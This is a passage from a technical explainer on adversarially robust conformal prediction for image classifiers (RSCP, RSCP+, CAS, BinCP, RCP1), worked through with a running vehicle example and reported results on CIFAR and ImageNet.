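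So for every permitted x̃, the robust set contains every label in the vanilla set for x. Since the vanilla set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, RSCP has robust coverage. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) write the same proof as a single chain of implications in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*.

Zargarbashi and colleagues state the argument for any upper bound on the score, so it doesn't depend on Gaussian noise, and a defender can use a tighter certificate without changing the proof. A loose certificate is still valid, but the prediction sets then include more wrong labels than necessary.

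Converted back to the scale of the smoothed score, the threshold drops from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). If q = 0.45, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(q) is −0.126, subtracting r/σ = 0.5 gives −0.626, and the new threshold is Φ(−0.626), or about 0.27. A label with a smoothed score of 0.30 is therefore outside the vanilla set but inside the robust one. It has to be included because the clean image could have given it a score as high as 0.49, which is above the original threshold.

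The table gives the lowered threshold for three starting values and four radii, all with σ = 0.5.

| Original threshold | r = 0.125 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |

Low thresholds fall less in absolute terms but more in proportion, which is a problem for the vehicle. Suppose the truck image's scores of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05 are smoothed scores, with the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over six classes, and the threshold is 0.10. At r = 0.125 the set is still {truck, bus, tractor}. At r = 0.25 the threshold drops to 0.037, car joins the set, and the system abstains. At r = 1 every label enters. A classifier whose calibration scores stayed high under noise, giving a threshold of 0.80, would still return {truck} alone at r = 0.5. A larger σ also reduces the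 shift but makes recognition harder.

### Bounding the test scores or the calibration scores

Lowering the threshold is equivalent to raising the scores of the test image. In the second version, the defender leaves the threshold at 0.10 and computes the upper bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(ŝ) + r/σ) for each label. The score for "car" rises from 0.05 to 0.13, so the label enters the set, as before. The defender must calculate this test-time bound for every label of every image for as long as the vehicle is in service.

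Alternatively, the engineer can lower the calibration scores in advance. With the Gaussian certificate, the engineer replaces the true label's smoothed score ŝ on each calibration image with its lower bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(ŝ) − r/σ), and takes the threshold from these n bounds. The vehicle then compares a new image's smoothed scores with that threshold without adjusting them.

Calibration uses only the true label of each image, so it needs n bounds, which the engineer computes once, before the vehicle leaves. With 99 calibration images, that means 99 bounds in total. A test-time method needs one bound per class for every new image, which is 100 bounds for the first ten images if there are ten classes, and 1,000 bounds per image if there are 1,000 classes.

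For RSCP, both versions produce the same sets. The certificate subtracts r/σ from every transformed score, which leaves their order unchanged, so the k-th smallest lowered score is the old threshold minus r/σ. The versions can differ when the certificate uses more information than the average score, because two images with the same smoothed score may then have different lower bounds, which can change the order of the calibration scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 using such a certificate, based on the distribution of scores, and the calibration-time version produced smaller sets.

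In their timing test, with 204 calibration images, 100 test images and 10,000 noisy copies per image, the test-time version took 3.08 seconds in total and the calibration-time version took 0.94 seconds. The test phase alone fell from 2.93 to 0.15 seconds. These times almost certainly exclude the forward passes, since the calibration images alone would need about two million of them. The calibration-time version therefore saves time in computing the bounds, but both versions still have to run the classifier on every noisy copy of every test image. Compared with running the classifier, ten extra evaluations of RSCP's simple formula per image take negligible time.

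Calibration-time bounds fix the radius in advance. If the crew needs to choose between r = 0.125 and r = 0.25 in the field, the engineer has to store a separate threshold, a single number, for each radius. With test-time bounds, the vehicle can keep one threshold and change r in the formula.

### The first experiments

In 2022, Gendler and colleagues tested RSCP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a target coverage of 90%. They split the held-out images into equal halves for calibration and testing, 5,000 each for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 each for ImageNet. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The ℓ2 budget was 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet, with σ set to twice the budget. A budget of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by little more than half a brightness step. They attacked vanilla conformal prediction with PGD, and the smoothed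 methods with the version of PGD that averages gradients over noisy copies.

The table shows coverage under attack when the score is the class probability. The middle column is for smoothed scores with the ordinary threshold, an intermediate case that Gendler and colleagues included.

| Dataset | Vanilla | Smoothed scores, threshold not lowered | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.27% | 86.78% | slightly above 90% |
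| CIFAR-100 | 29.24% | 87.10% | slightly above 90% |
| ImageNet | 38.02% | 88.12% | slightly above 90% |

Most of the improvement came before RSCP lowered the threshold. But comparing the first two columns doesn't separate the effect of averaging the scores from the effect of training, because the vanilla method used a classifier trained on clean images and the smoothed methods used one trained with noise. Training with noise made a large difference to accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of the clean-trained classifier from 89.94% to 26.7%, but that of the classifier trained with σ = 0.25 only from 75.19% to 65.18%.

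An engineer can also use the intermediate case, leaving the threshold alone to keep the smaller sets and computing the lowest coverage that an attack could cause. This is the calculation that gave 64% in the earlier example, with r/σ on the transformed scale as the largest permitted drop. Gendler and colleagues found that this proved minimum was close to the coverage they measured under attack. The true worst-case coverage lies between the two, so the certificate was not very pessimistic on average, at least at these small radii.

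RSCP produced larger sets than the intermediate method, which produced larger sets than the vanilla method. RSCP's sets were close to useless when the classifier was trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.125, coverage was valid but the average set contained nine of the ten labels. Gendler and colleagues also tried the intermediate method with a classifier trained on attacked noisy images, an approach by Hadi Salman and colleagues, and got smaller sets than with noise training alone.

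With class probabilities as scores, coverage on CIFAR-10 also varied greatly between classes and tended to fall short for four of the ten: bird, cat, deer and dog. APS kept coverage steady across classes but produced larger sets.

The sets were about as large on clean images as on attacked ones, and coverage on clean images exceeded 90%. RSCP allows for an attack on every image because the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has altered. Gendler and colleagues suggest running an attack detector first and using RSCP only when it raises an alarm. That would make the sets smaller when there is no alarm, but an attacked image that the detector missed would get a vanilla set, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

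All these results used scores estimated by averaging over 256 noisy copies of each image for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet. Gendler and colleagues found that using more copies barely changed coverage or set size, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan and colleagues later pointed out that without such a bound, the guarantee does not hold for the sets RSCP actually computes.

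## Why did the first guarantee fail in practice, and what did the repair cost?

Yan and colleagues found a flaw in RSCP. Its certificate limits only how far the exact smoothed score can move, but the method compares estimates of that score, each with its own sampling error. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the uncorrected sets as only asymptotically valid, meaning that the guarantee holds in the limit as m, the number of noisy copies, goes to infinity.

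The practical damage seems to have been small. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 256 copies is at most 0.031. When Yan and colleagues reran RSCP under attack, coverage was still above 90% on all three datasets. But RSCP is meant to hold against attacks nobody has tried yet, and the engineer needs the proof for that.

### The size of the margin

The standard repair is a finite-sample correction, a safety margin that covers the estimation error with high probability. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for any average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − η, the estimate lies within

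√( ln(2/η) / (2m) )

of the exact value. At η = 0.001, ln(2/η) is 7.6, so the margin is about 0.02 for 10,000 copies and 0.2 for 100. The vehicle's threshold is 0.10, so with 100 copies the uncertainty is twice as large as the threshold. Because m is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many forward passes.

The threshold depends on the whole calibration set, so a margin for one score isn't enough. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration images, each with a bound that holds with probability 99.9%. The probability that all 10,000 bounds hold is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. They concluded that bounding every calibration score at once was too difficult and looked for a way to avoid it.

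### RSCP+

RSCP+ eliminates estimation error from the calibration scores by using the estimate itself as the conformity score. This score, ŝₘ(x, y), is the average base score of label y over m fresh noisy copies of x. It is random, as is APS, but conformal prediction allows random scores as long as the defender computes them the same way for calibration and test images. Coverage on clean images then follows from the usual rank argument.

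The exact score is only needed as a bridge between the clean image x and the attacked image x̃. Let c = √(ln(1/β)/(2m)) be the one-sided version of Hoeffding's margin, which fails with probability at most β. The bridge has three parts:

1. On the clean image, the exact score of the true label is at least ŝₘ(x, y) − c, except with probability β.
2. Going from x to x̃ lowers the exact score by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale.
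3. On the attacked image, the estimate ŝₘ(x̃, y) is at least the exact score minus c, again except with probability β.

So with probability at least 1 − 2β,

ŝₘ(x̃, y) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹( ŝₘ(x, y) − c ) − r/σ ) − c.

To pay for the two possible failures, the engineer calibrates with an error rate of α − 2β instead of α, which gives a slightly lower threshold q. The vehicle then returns every label whose estimated score is at least

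Φ( Φ⁻¹(q − c) − r/σ ) − c.

The set misses the true label with probability at most (α − 2β) + 2β = α. The argument covers the noise drawn for one attacked image, so it requires the attacker to commit to x̃ before the vehicle draws its noise.

The stricter error rate has little effect. With β = 0.001 and 99 calibration images, the threshold becomes the 9th smallest score instead of the 10th. The margin c has a much larger effect because it enters twice. Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and 256 copies, which gives c = 0.116. The vehicle's threshold of 0.10 is smaller than that, so q − c is negative and every set contains all ten labels. With r/σ = 0.5, the threshold must exceed about 0.36 to exclude a label with an estimated score of zero.

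More copies help, but slowly. If we keep the threshold at 0.10 for simplicity, the vehicle would need about 5,200 copies per image before it could exclude any label. With 10,000 copies, the cut-off is 0.010, compared with 0.037 for RSCP without the correction. The truck image would get the same four labels as before, and the system would still abstain.

Yan and colleagues tested RSCP+ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with radius r = 0.125 and noise level σ = 0.25, and on ImageNet with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Without further changes to the scores, every prediction set contained all the labels in its dataset (10, 100 and 1,000 respectively), both with class probabilities and with APS. Before the correction, the class-probability sets had averaged 2.1, 14.3 and 16.6 labels under attack. On CIFAR-10, changing the noise level or increasing the radius did not make the corrected sets informative.

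### Why many classes make it worse

In RSCP+, the margin only has to hold for the true label, because coverage doesn't depend on the wrong ones. A defender who wants valid bounds for all K labels of an image at once needs a larger margin. If each bound may fail with probability η, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as Kη. To keep that probability at or below η, each bound may fail with probability at most η/K, so the margin becomes √(ln(2K/η)/(2m)). The table gives its size at η = 0.001.

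| Noisy copies (m) | 1 label | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.269 |
| 256 | 0.122 | 0.139 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

The margin grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from one label to 1,000 widens it by 38%. The large number of wrong labels with low scores probably matters more. With 1,000 classes the average class probability is 0.001, and even the smallest margin in the table is about twenty times that. Nearly all the wrong labels have scores close to zero, so they enter the prediction set together once the cut-off reaches zero, and there are 999 of them instead of nine.

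A margin that adapts to the scores can soften this. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most erratic scores possible, while the empirical Bernstein inequality uses their measured variance V:

√( 2V·ln(2/β) / m ) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(m − 1)).

For a wrong label that scores almost zero on every copy, V is close to zero and only the second term remains. That term is 0.070 with 256 copies and 0.002 with 10,000, while Hoeffding's margin is 0.116 and 0.019. For a label whose scores jump between 0 and 1, the Bernstein margin is wider than Hoeffding's. RSCP+ can use the Bernstein margin only for the camera image. The defender never sees the clean original and can't measure the variance of its scores, so part 1 of the bridge has to keep Hoeffding's margin.

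### Reshaping the scores before smoothing

Yan and colleagues offered two remedies for the trivial sets. The cheaper one, post-training transformation (PTT), leaves the classifier alone and changes the score.

RSCP lowers its threshold by r/σ on the transformed scale. If many true-label scores lie just below the old threshold, the lower one includes them, and coverage rises well above the 90% target. The excess is roughly r/σ times the density of true-label scores at the threshold. Excess coverage makes the prediction sets larger, so the defender wants few scores near the threshold. To spread the scores out, the defender can stretch the scores of the individual noisy copies before averaging them. This preserves the certificate if the stretched scores stay between 0 and 1, whereas stretching the smoothed scores directly would break it.

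PTT does this in two steps. It first replaces a score by its rank among the true-label scores of 500 held-out images, so that a score higher than 30% of them becomes 0.30. It then passes the rank u through a steep S-shaped curve,

g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − α)/T)), with α = 0.1 and T = 1/400.

A rank of 0.11 becomes 0.98 and a rank of 0.09 becomes 0.02. Almost every noisy copy therefore gets a value close to 1 if the label's score is above the lowest tenth of the held-out scores, and close to 0 if it isn't. The smoothed score is roughly the share of copies for which the label's score is above that tenth.

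Applying g would change nothing in vanilla conformal prediction, because g never reverses the order of two scores. It matters with smoothing because averaging the reshaped scores gives a different result from reshaping their average. PTT also leaves room for the sampling margin. If the threshold after PTT is 0.5, then with 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5 the corrected cut-off is about 0.10, so a label that wins on fewer than a tenth of the copies is excluded from the prediction set. Without PTT, the vehicle's threshold of 0.10 was smaller than the margin.

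Yan and colleagues checked the reasoning on CIFAR-10 with uncorrected RSCP. Before RSCP lowered the threshold, the average set had 1.48 labels without PTT and 1.47 with it. Lowering the threshold added 0.63 labels without PTT and 0.31, about half as many, with it. They also constructed an artificial case in which PTT makes the sets slightly larger because the classifier has a small preference for the wrong label outside the range of the data, but this didn't happen on the real datasets.

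### Training for small robust sets

The second remedy, robust conformal training (RCT), changes the classifier. It builds on conformal training, a method by David Stutz and colleagues that rehearses conformal prediction during training. Each batch of training images is divided in two. One part sets a threshold, and the other receives prediction sets based on it. Both the threshold and membership in the set are softened so that they have gradients. RCT adds the two steps that RSCP adds, smoothing (with eight noisy copies per image) and the lowered threshold. If w(x, k) is the soft membership of label k, between 0 and 1, the training loss is

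1 − w(x, y) + λ · max( 0, Σₖ w(x, k) − 1 ).

The first part of the training loss penalises leaving the true label out of the prediction set, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises every label in the set beyond one. Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, which took about 95 minutes for CIFAR-10 on two V100 graphics processors.

Conformal training has to include the noise that RSCP adds. With the original conformal training, which leaves it out, the average CIFAR-10 set under uncorrected RSCP with class probabilities grew from 2.11 to 3.50 labels. With RCT, which includes it, the average set shrank to 1.93.

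The table shows average set sizes for RSCP+ with 256 noisy copies. A dash means Yan and colleagues give no result for that combination.

| Dataset and score | RSCP+ alone | With PTT | With PTT and RCT | With PTT and Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class probability | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 | – |
| CIFAR-100, class probability | 100 | 26.06 | 18.30 | – |
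| CIFAR-100, APS | 100 | 21.96 | 20.01 | – |
| ImageNet, class probability | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 59.12 |
| ImageNet, APS | 1,000 | 94.66 | – | 70.87 |

Yan and colleagues report these as gains of up to 4.36 times on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. The ratios are correct, but they look large because the baseline set contains every label. Compared with the sets from uncorrected RSCP, which had no valid proof, the corrected sets with PTT are about the same size on CIFAR-10 (2.29 labels against 2.11) but still more than three times as large on ImageNet.

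PTT produced most of the improvement. RCT helped on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it made no difference with class probabilities and made the APS sets slightly larger. That hardly justifies retraining for a vehicle whose classifier has ten classes. PTT needs 500 extra labelled images and added about 10% to the time for computing scores. The extra images alone don't explain the improvement, since the baseline had them in its calibration set and still returned every label.

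The method also occasionally fails completely, which the averages don't show. The ImageNet average of 59.12 labels has a standard deviation of 135.87 over 50 random splits into calibration and test images. Yan and colleagues attribute this to trivial predictions during the 50 runs. The numbers are consistent with one split in which every set had all 1,000 labels and an average of about 40 labels in the other 49. If the vehicle's calibration set causes such a failure, the system abstains on every image until someone recalibrates it. The engineer could detect this before the vehicle leaves by checking after calibration whether the cut-off is at or below zero.

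More noisy copies reduce the size of the sets and the risk of such a failure. With PTT, class probabilities and the Bernstein margin, the ImageNet sets averaged 19.68 labels at 512 copies and 10.34 at 1,024. On CIFAR-10, with Hoeffding's margin, sixteen times as many copies reduced the average only from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

### CAS: the whole distribution instead of the mean

PTT and RCT keep RSCP's certificate, which uses only the average score. Zargarbashi and colleagues brought a tighter certificate by Kumar and colleagues to conformal prediction with CDF-aware sets (CAS). This certificate uses the distribution of the scores. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each number b, the share of noisy copies on which the label's score is at most b.

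CAS first divides the range of scores into bins with edges 0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < b_J = 1. For each inner edge bⱼ, let Gⱼ be the share of noisy copies on which the score is above it. "Above bⱼ" is a yes-or-no question, so the Gaussian certificate applies to each share separately: no permitted change can reduce Gⱼ below Φ(Φ⁻¹(Gⱼ) − r/σ). CAS then converts these worst-case shares back into an average, counting every score as if it were at the bottom of its bin:

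ŝ(x̃, y) ≥ Σⱼ (bⱼ − bⱼ₋₁) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(Gⱼ) − r/σ ), with j running from 1 to J − 1.

The upper bound works the same way, with +r/σ and every score counted at the top of its bin.

Take a calibration image of a truck with a smoothed score of 0.55, and three bins with inner edges at 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose 5% of the noisy copies score below 0.5, 90% fall in the middle bin and 5% score above 0.6. Then G₁ is 0.95 and G₂ is 0.05. With r/σ = 0.5, the certificate lowers them to 0.874 and 0.016, and the bound is

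0.5 × 0.874 + 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.44.

The certificate based on the average alone guarantees only that the score stays at or above 0.35. The bins give a higher bound because they rule out that certificate's worst case, in which 55% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0.

The improvement depends on the score distribution and the bins. If the scores were 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the others, both shares would be 0.55, and the three bins would give a bound of 0.21, which is worse than 0.35 because every score of 1 counts as 0.6. Finer bins remove most of this loss. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that combining the average and the bins is provably tighter than using the bins alone, but they use only the bins. PTT and RCT change the scores and CAS changes the certificate, so a defender could also use them together.

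### Correcting CAS

CAS also estimates its shares from m copies, so it needs margins too. Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the certificate at calibration and allow the corrections a total failure probability of η. They divide half of η equally among the n calibration images, or η/(2n) each, and the other half among the K labels of the test image, or η/(2K) each. They then compute the threshold from the corrected lower bounds with an error rate of α − η. Dividing the second half among all K labels is stricter than coverage requires, since the proof uses the test-time margin only for the true label.

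Calibration uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Its margin has the same formula as Hoeffding's but covers the whole CDF at once, so using more bins doesn't widen it. With η = 0.001, 99 calibration images and 10,000 copies, the margin is 0.025. Subtracting it from both shares in the truck example lowers the bound from 0.44 to 0.41. With 100 copies, the margin is 0.25 and the bound drops to 0.25, which is lower than the uncorrected bound from the average alone.

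This is the simultaneous bound over all calibration scores that Yan and colleagues had considered too difficult. The logarithm makes it practical. At 10,000 copies, dividing the failure probability among even 10,000 calibration images widens the margin only from 0.019, the value for a single score, to 0.030.

On the vehicle, the system adds a Bernstein margin to each label's average score and compares the result with the stored threshold. The choice of inequality matters because most candidate labels for a test image are wrong. If a label scores zero on all 10,000 noisy copies in a ten-class problem, the DKW margin must still allow for a score of 1 on 2.3% of the noise distribution, and an attack with r/σ = 0.5 could raise that share to nearly 7%. The Bernstein margin adds less than 0.003 to the label's average score. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, moving the correction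 to calibration helped CAS considerably but made little difference to RSCP. With the corrections applied on CIFAR-10, RSCP's prediction sets grew to almost all ten labels at larger radii, while those of CAS stayed small.

These results used 10,000 noisy copies of every image. At that rate, the vehicle needs 990,000 forward passes to calibrate once on 99 images, and then 10,000 passes for each camera image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that CAS sets become significantly larger with fewer than 2,000 copies, and trivial at higher coverage targets or radii.

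The first guarantee seems to have failed because its statistical margins were too wide. With 2,000 copies and 100 calibration images, the DKW margin at η = 0.001 is 0.057. If the true label of a calibration image scores above the lowest inner edge on fewer than 6% of the copies, its lower bound is zero. Once about a tenth of the calibration images have a lower bound of zero, the threshold for 90% coverage is also zero, and every prediction set contains every label. A 95% target takes only half as many such images, and a larger radius pushes more of the bounds towards zero. With 1,000 classes, the margin on test images also enlarges the sets, because a wrong label that scores zero on all 2,000 copies still gets a Bernstein margin of 0.019, and any threshold below that admits it. BinCP, the later method by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, reduces each noisy score to a yes or a no, which allows a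 tighter margin from the Clopper–Pearson interval.

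## How few forward passes are enough?

BinCP, short for binarized conformal prediction, cut the number of noisy copies on CIFAR-10 from about 2,000 per image to about 150. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method still adds Gaussian noise and runs the classifier on every copy, but instead of averaging a label's scores, it counts how often they reach a fixed level τ. Each copy on which the score reaches τ is a vote for the label. The label enters the prediction set if its vote share is at least p:

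Pr[ s(x + ε, y) ≥ τ ] ≥ p,

where the probability is over the noise ε. One copy can be a vote for several labels or for none.

### Choosing p and τ

The engineer picks one of the two numbers, p or τ, and calibration determines the other. In their image experiments, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski set p to 0.6. For each calibration image, the engineer finds the highest level that the true label's score reaches on at least 60% of the copies. If the true label's scores on ten copies of a truck image were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, this level would be 0.4, the sixth highest score. The level is a conformity score, so the usual rank argument applies. With 99 calibration images and a 90% target, τ is the 10th smallest of the 99 levels. With a probability of at least 90%, the true label of a new clean image then has a vote share of at least 0.6.

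The engineer can also fix τ first, compute the true label's vote share on each calibration image, and use the 10th smallest share as p. If the scores vary continuously, both routes give the same pairs of p and τ. For example, if calibrating with p = 0.6 gives some τ, calibrating with that τ gives back 0.6. A higher p goes with a lower τ. The proof assumes that the engineer fixed the first of the two numbers in advance, so it no longer holds if they try many values of p on the calibration images and keep the one with the smallest sets. Doing so would gain little anyway, since Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that small changes in p made no difference.

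### One certificate for every image

A vote share is an average of zeros and ones, so the Gaussian certificate applies to it directly. For p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, subtracting r/σ = 0.5 gives −0.247, and Φ(−0.247) is 0.40. The vehicle therefore accepts every label with a vote share of at least 0.40 and leaves τ unchanged. With a probability of at least 90%, the true label's share on the clean image is at least 0.60, in which case no permitted change to the image can push it below 0.40.

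Suppose τ is 0.10 and the truck image has vote shares of 0.95 for truck, 0.80 for bus, 0.55 for tractor and 0.05 for car. The set is {truck, bus} at the original requirement of 0.60. Lowering the requirement to 0.40 adds tractor, but the set still has only three labels and the system doesn't abstain.

The calculation uses p, r and σ but not the image, so one certificate covers all images. CAS needs at least one certificate per calibration image because its bound depends on the distribution of that image's scores. BinCP also makes it easy to change the radius in the field, because the vehicle keeps the same p and τ and recomputes one number, which is 0.50 for r = 0.125, 0.23 for r = 0.5 and 0.04 for r = 1.

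Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that the single certificate gives the same sets as bounding every calibration image or every test image. The proof requires that raising a share to its upper bound and then lowering the result to its lower bound returns the original share. Gaussian noise satisfies this because the certificate adds r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale and then subtracts it. Uniform noise and a scheme that randomly flips bits in binary data also satisfy it. The single certificate saves little time, though, because the forward passes take far longer than computing the bounds.

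### Why votes need fewer copies

The larger saving comes from comparing the sampling margin with a larger number. RSCP+ compared it with the vehicle's threshold of 0.10, and with 256 copies the margin exceeded that threshold. In BinCP, the low number is τ, but the margin applies only to the vote share, where the requirement is 0.60 before the certificate and 0.40 after it. PTT's steep curve had a similar effect, but BinCP uses an exact step and doesn't need the 500 extra images. BinCP also accepts unbounded scores, such as logits, although class probabilities gave smaller sets in the experiments.

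Votes also allow a better margin. If the copies are independent, the number of votes follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson interval uses that distribution's exact probabilities. If a label gets 90 votes from 150 copies, the lower end of the interval is the true share at which 90 or more votes would occur with exactly the permitted failure probability. The upper end is the share at which 90 or fewer votes would occur with that probability. Hoeffding's margin, by contrast, is the same whether the label got half the votes or none.

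The Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding margins differ most for shares near 0 and 1, and less near one half. For the vehicle, with 99 calibration images, ten classes and a total failure probability of η = 0.001, BinCP divides η among 109 bounds. A label with no votes in 150 copies could then have a true share of up to 0.074 by Clopper–Pearson and 0.197 by Hoeffding. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared Clopper–Pearson and Bernstein intervals on simulated scores from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. For levels of 0.6 and above, the Clopper–Pearson error with 100 samples was smaller than the Bernstein error with 250.

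The engineer applies the corrections twice, as in RSCP+. At calibration, the engineer can conclude from 90 votes out of 150 only that the true share is at least 0.42. The certificate lowers that bound to 0.24. On the vehicle, a label stays in the set unless the upper end of its interval is below 0.24, so 16 votes out of 150 are enough to include it. As with CAS, the engineer also calibrates with an error rate of α − η.

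At 150 copies, the sampling corrections reduce the required share of votes from 0.40 to about 0.11. With Hoeffding's margin, five votes would be enough, a share of about 0.03. At a required share of 0.11, the truck image keeps its three labels, because car would get only seven or eight votes on average. But a wrong label that reached τ on an eighth of the copies would usually be included, and excluding it reliably would take more copies. With 2,000 copies, the required share is about 0.31.

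With too few copies, BinCP fails just as RSCP+ did. At 50 copies and the same η, a label with no votes could have a true share of 0.21, while the certified requirement has dropped to 0.15, so every set contains all ten labels. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that BinCP's sets were trivial with 40 copies but not with 50. The minimum number of copies depends on η and on the number of calibration images and classes. Larger radii need more copies because the requirement gets closer to zero. At r = 1, the vehicle would need roughly 500 copies for BinCP to exclude any label.

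### An exact version for the ℓ1 norm

BinCP can work without sampling if the threat model uses the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.25, the attacker can change one colour value by a quarter of its range or 25 values by a hundredth each. The Gaussian certificate already covers such changes, because the ℓ2 norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 norm.

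Uniform noise gives a better bound. If the noise on each value is uniform over an interval of width 2λ, an attacker with budget r can lower a vote share by at most r/(2λ). For a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval is 1.73 wide, so at r = 0.25 a share of 0.60 can fall only to 0.46. In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a technique that replaces the random draws with a finite collection of noise patterns. Running the model on all of them gives the exact vote share, so there is no need for a confidence interval or a failure probability. With it, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report significantly smaller prediction sets than with Gaussian noise at every radius they tested.

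Exact shares still take many forward passes, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski don't state how many. The protection also covers only small changes to an image. Shifting all 3,072 values by one brightness step is an ℓ1 change of about 12, almost fifty times the budget of 0.25.

### RCP1: one noisy copy

RCP1, short for robust conformal prediction with one sample, gets by with a single forward pass per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed it in 2025. It has four steps:

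1. Add noise once to each calibration image, run the classifier once, and record the true label's score.
2. Raise the coverage target from 1 − α to 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).
3. Compute the threshold q from the noisy scores as in vanilla conformal prediction, with an error rate of α′.
4. For a new image, draw fresh noise, run the classifier once, and return every label whose score is at least q.

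With σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. A radius of 0.25 adds r/σ = 0.5, which raises the target to Φ(1.78) = 96.3%. A radius of 0.5 adds 1, which raises it to Φ(2.28) = 98.9%. The rest is vanilla conformal prediction on noisy images, using the raised target. With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the third smallest score at r = 0.25 and the smallest at r = 0.5, compared with the 10th smallest at the original 90% target.

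RCP1 doesn't estimate averages or vote shares, so it needs no finite-sample correction. Calibrating the vehicle takes 99 forward passes, compared with 14,850 for BinCP with 150 copies and 990,000 for CAS with 10,000. In experiments, RCP1's sets were about as large as BinCP's were with 70 to 110 copies.

### Why one copy is enough

The other smoothing methods bound how far a label's score can move, while RCP1 applies the certificate to coverage. In the proof, the calibration images and their noise are held fixed, which also fixes q. For a clean image x with true label y, β is the probability that the score of y reaches q, taken over the noise the vehicle has yet to draw. If β is 0.8, the prediction set for this image contains the true label on 80% of runs.

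The proof starts with coverage over the noise. Adding independent noise to every image leaves the noisy examples exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to them. Therefore β, averaged over calibration sets and clean test images, is at least 1 − α′.

Next comes the certificate. For any noisy image, the score of y either reaches q or doesn't, so β is a vote share. A permitted change can reduce it at most to

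c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The last step is convexity. We want the average of c(β) over all images, but the first step only gives the average of β. The two are linked because c is convex, which means that its slope increases as β grows. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average (Jensen's inequality). Since c is also increasing,

average of c(β) ≥ c(average of β) ≥ c(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

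The slope increases because the worst function's half-space starts on the side away from x̃, where the attacked cloud is thinnest relative to the clean one. As β grows, the half-space reaches regions where the attacked cloud is relatively denser, so each percentage point of β adds more of the attacked cloud than the last.

For a given average β, convexity makes the worst case the one in which every image has the same β. Suppose the average is 0.9 and r/σ = 0.5. If half the images have β = 1 and the other half have β = 0.8, an attack leaves the first half at 1 and can reduce the second half to 0.63, so the average is still at least 0.82. If every image has β = 0.9, an attack can reduce all of them to 0.78. The guarantee has to use the lower figure. Real images are probably more like the first case, with the true label almost always included for many of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe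 the bound as very conservative compared with the coverage they measured under attack.

The proof does not depend on the output being a set of labels, so RCP1 also works for numerical predictions and image regions. Zargarbashi and colleagues used it on street scenes, where the system must mask every area that may contain a car and may miss at most 15% of the car pixels on average. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the robust mask covered an average of 11.0% of the image and missed 8.3% of the car pixels, while the ordinary mask covered 8.3% of the image and missed 14.0% of the car pixels.

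### How many calibration images RCP1 needs

The higher target requires more calibration images. Vanilla conformal prediction returns trivial sets when α(n + 1) is less than one. For RCP1 the same rule applies to α′, so the calibration set must contain at least 1/α′ − 1 images. The table gives this minimum for σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%.

| Radius r | Calibrate at | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|---|
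| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.125 | 93.7% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 |
| 1 | 99.95% | 1,937 |

The number of calibration images needed rises so steeply with r because the tail of the normal distribution is thin. With the minimum number of images, the threshold is the lowest calibration score, so one mislabelled or unreadable image can make every set much larger. The vehicle's 99 images are just enough for r = 0.5, so its threshold has this weakness. To set the threshold at the 10th smallest score, as in vanilla conformal prediction, the engineer would need 267 images for r = 0.25 and 888 for r = 0.5.

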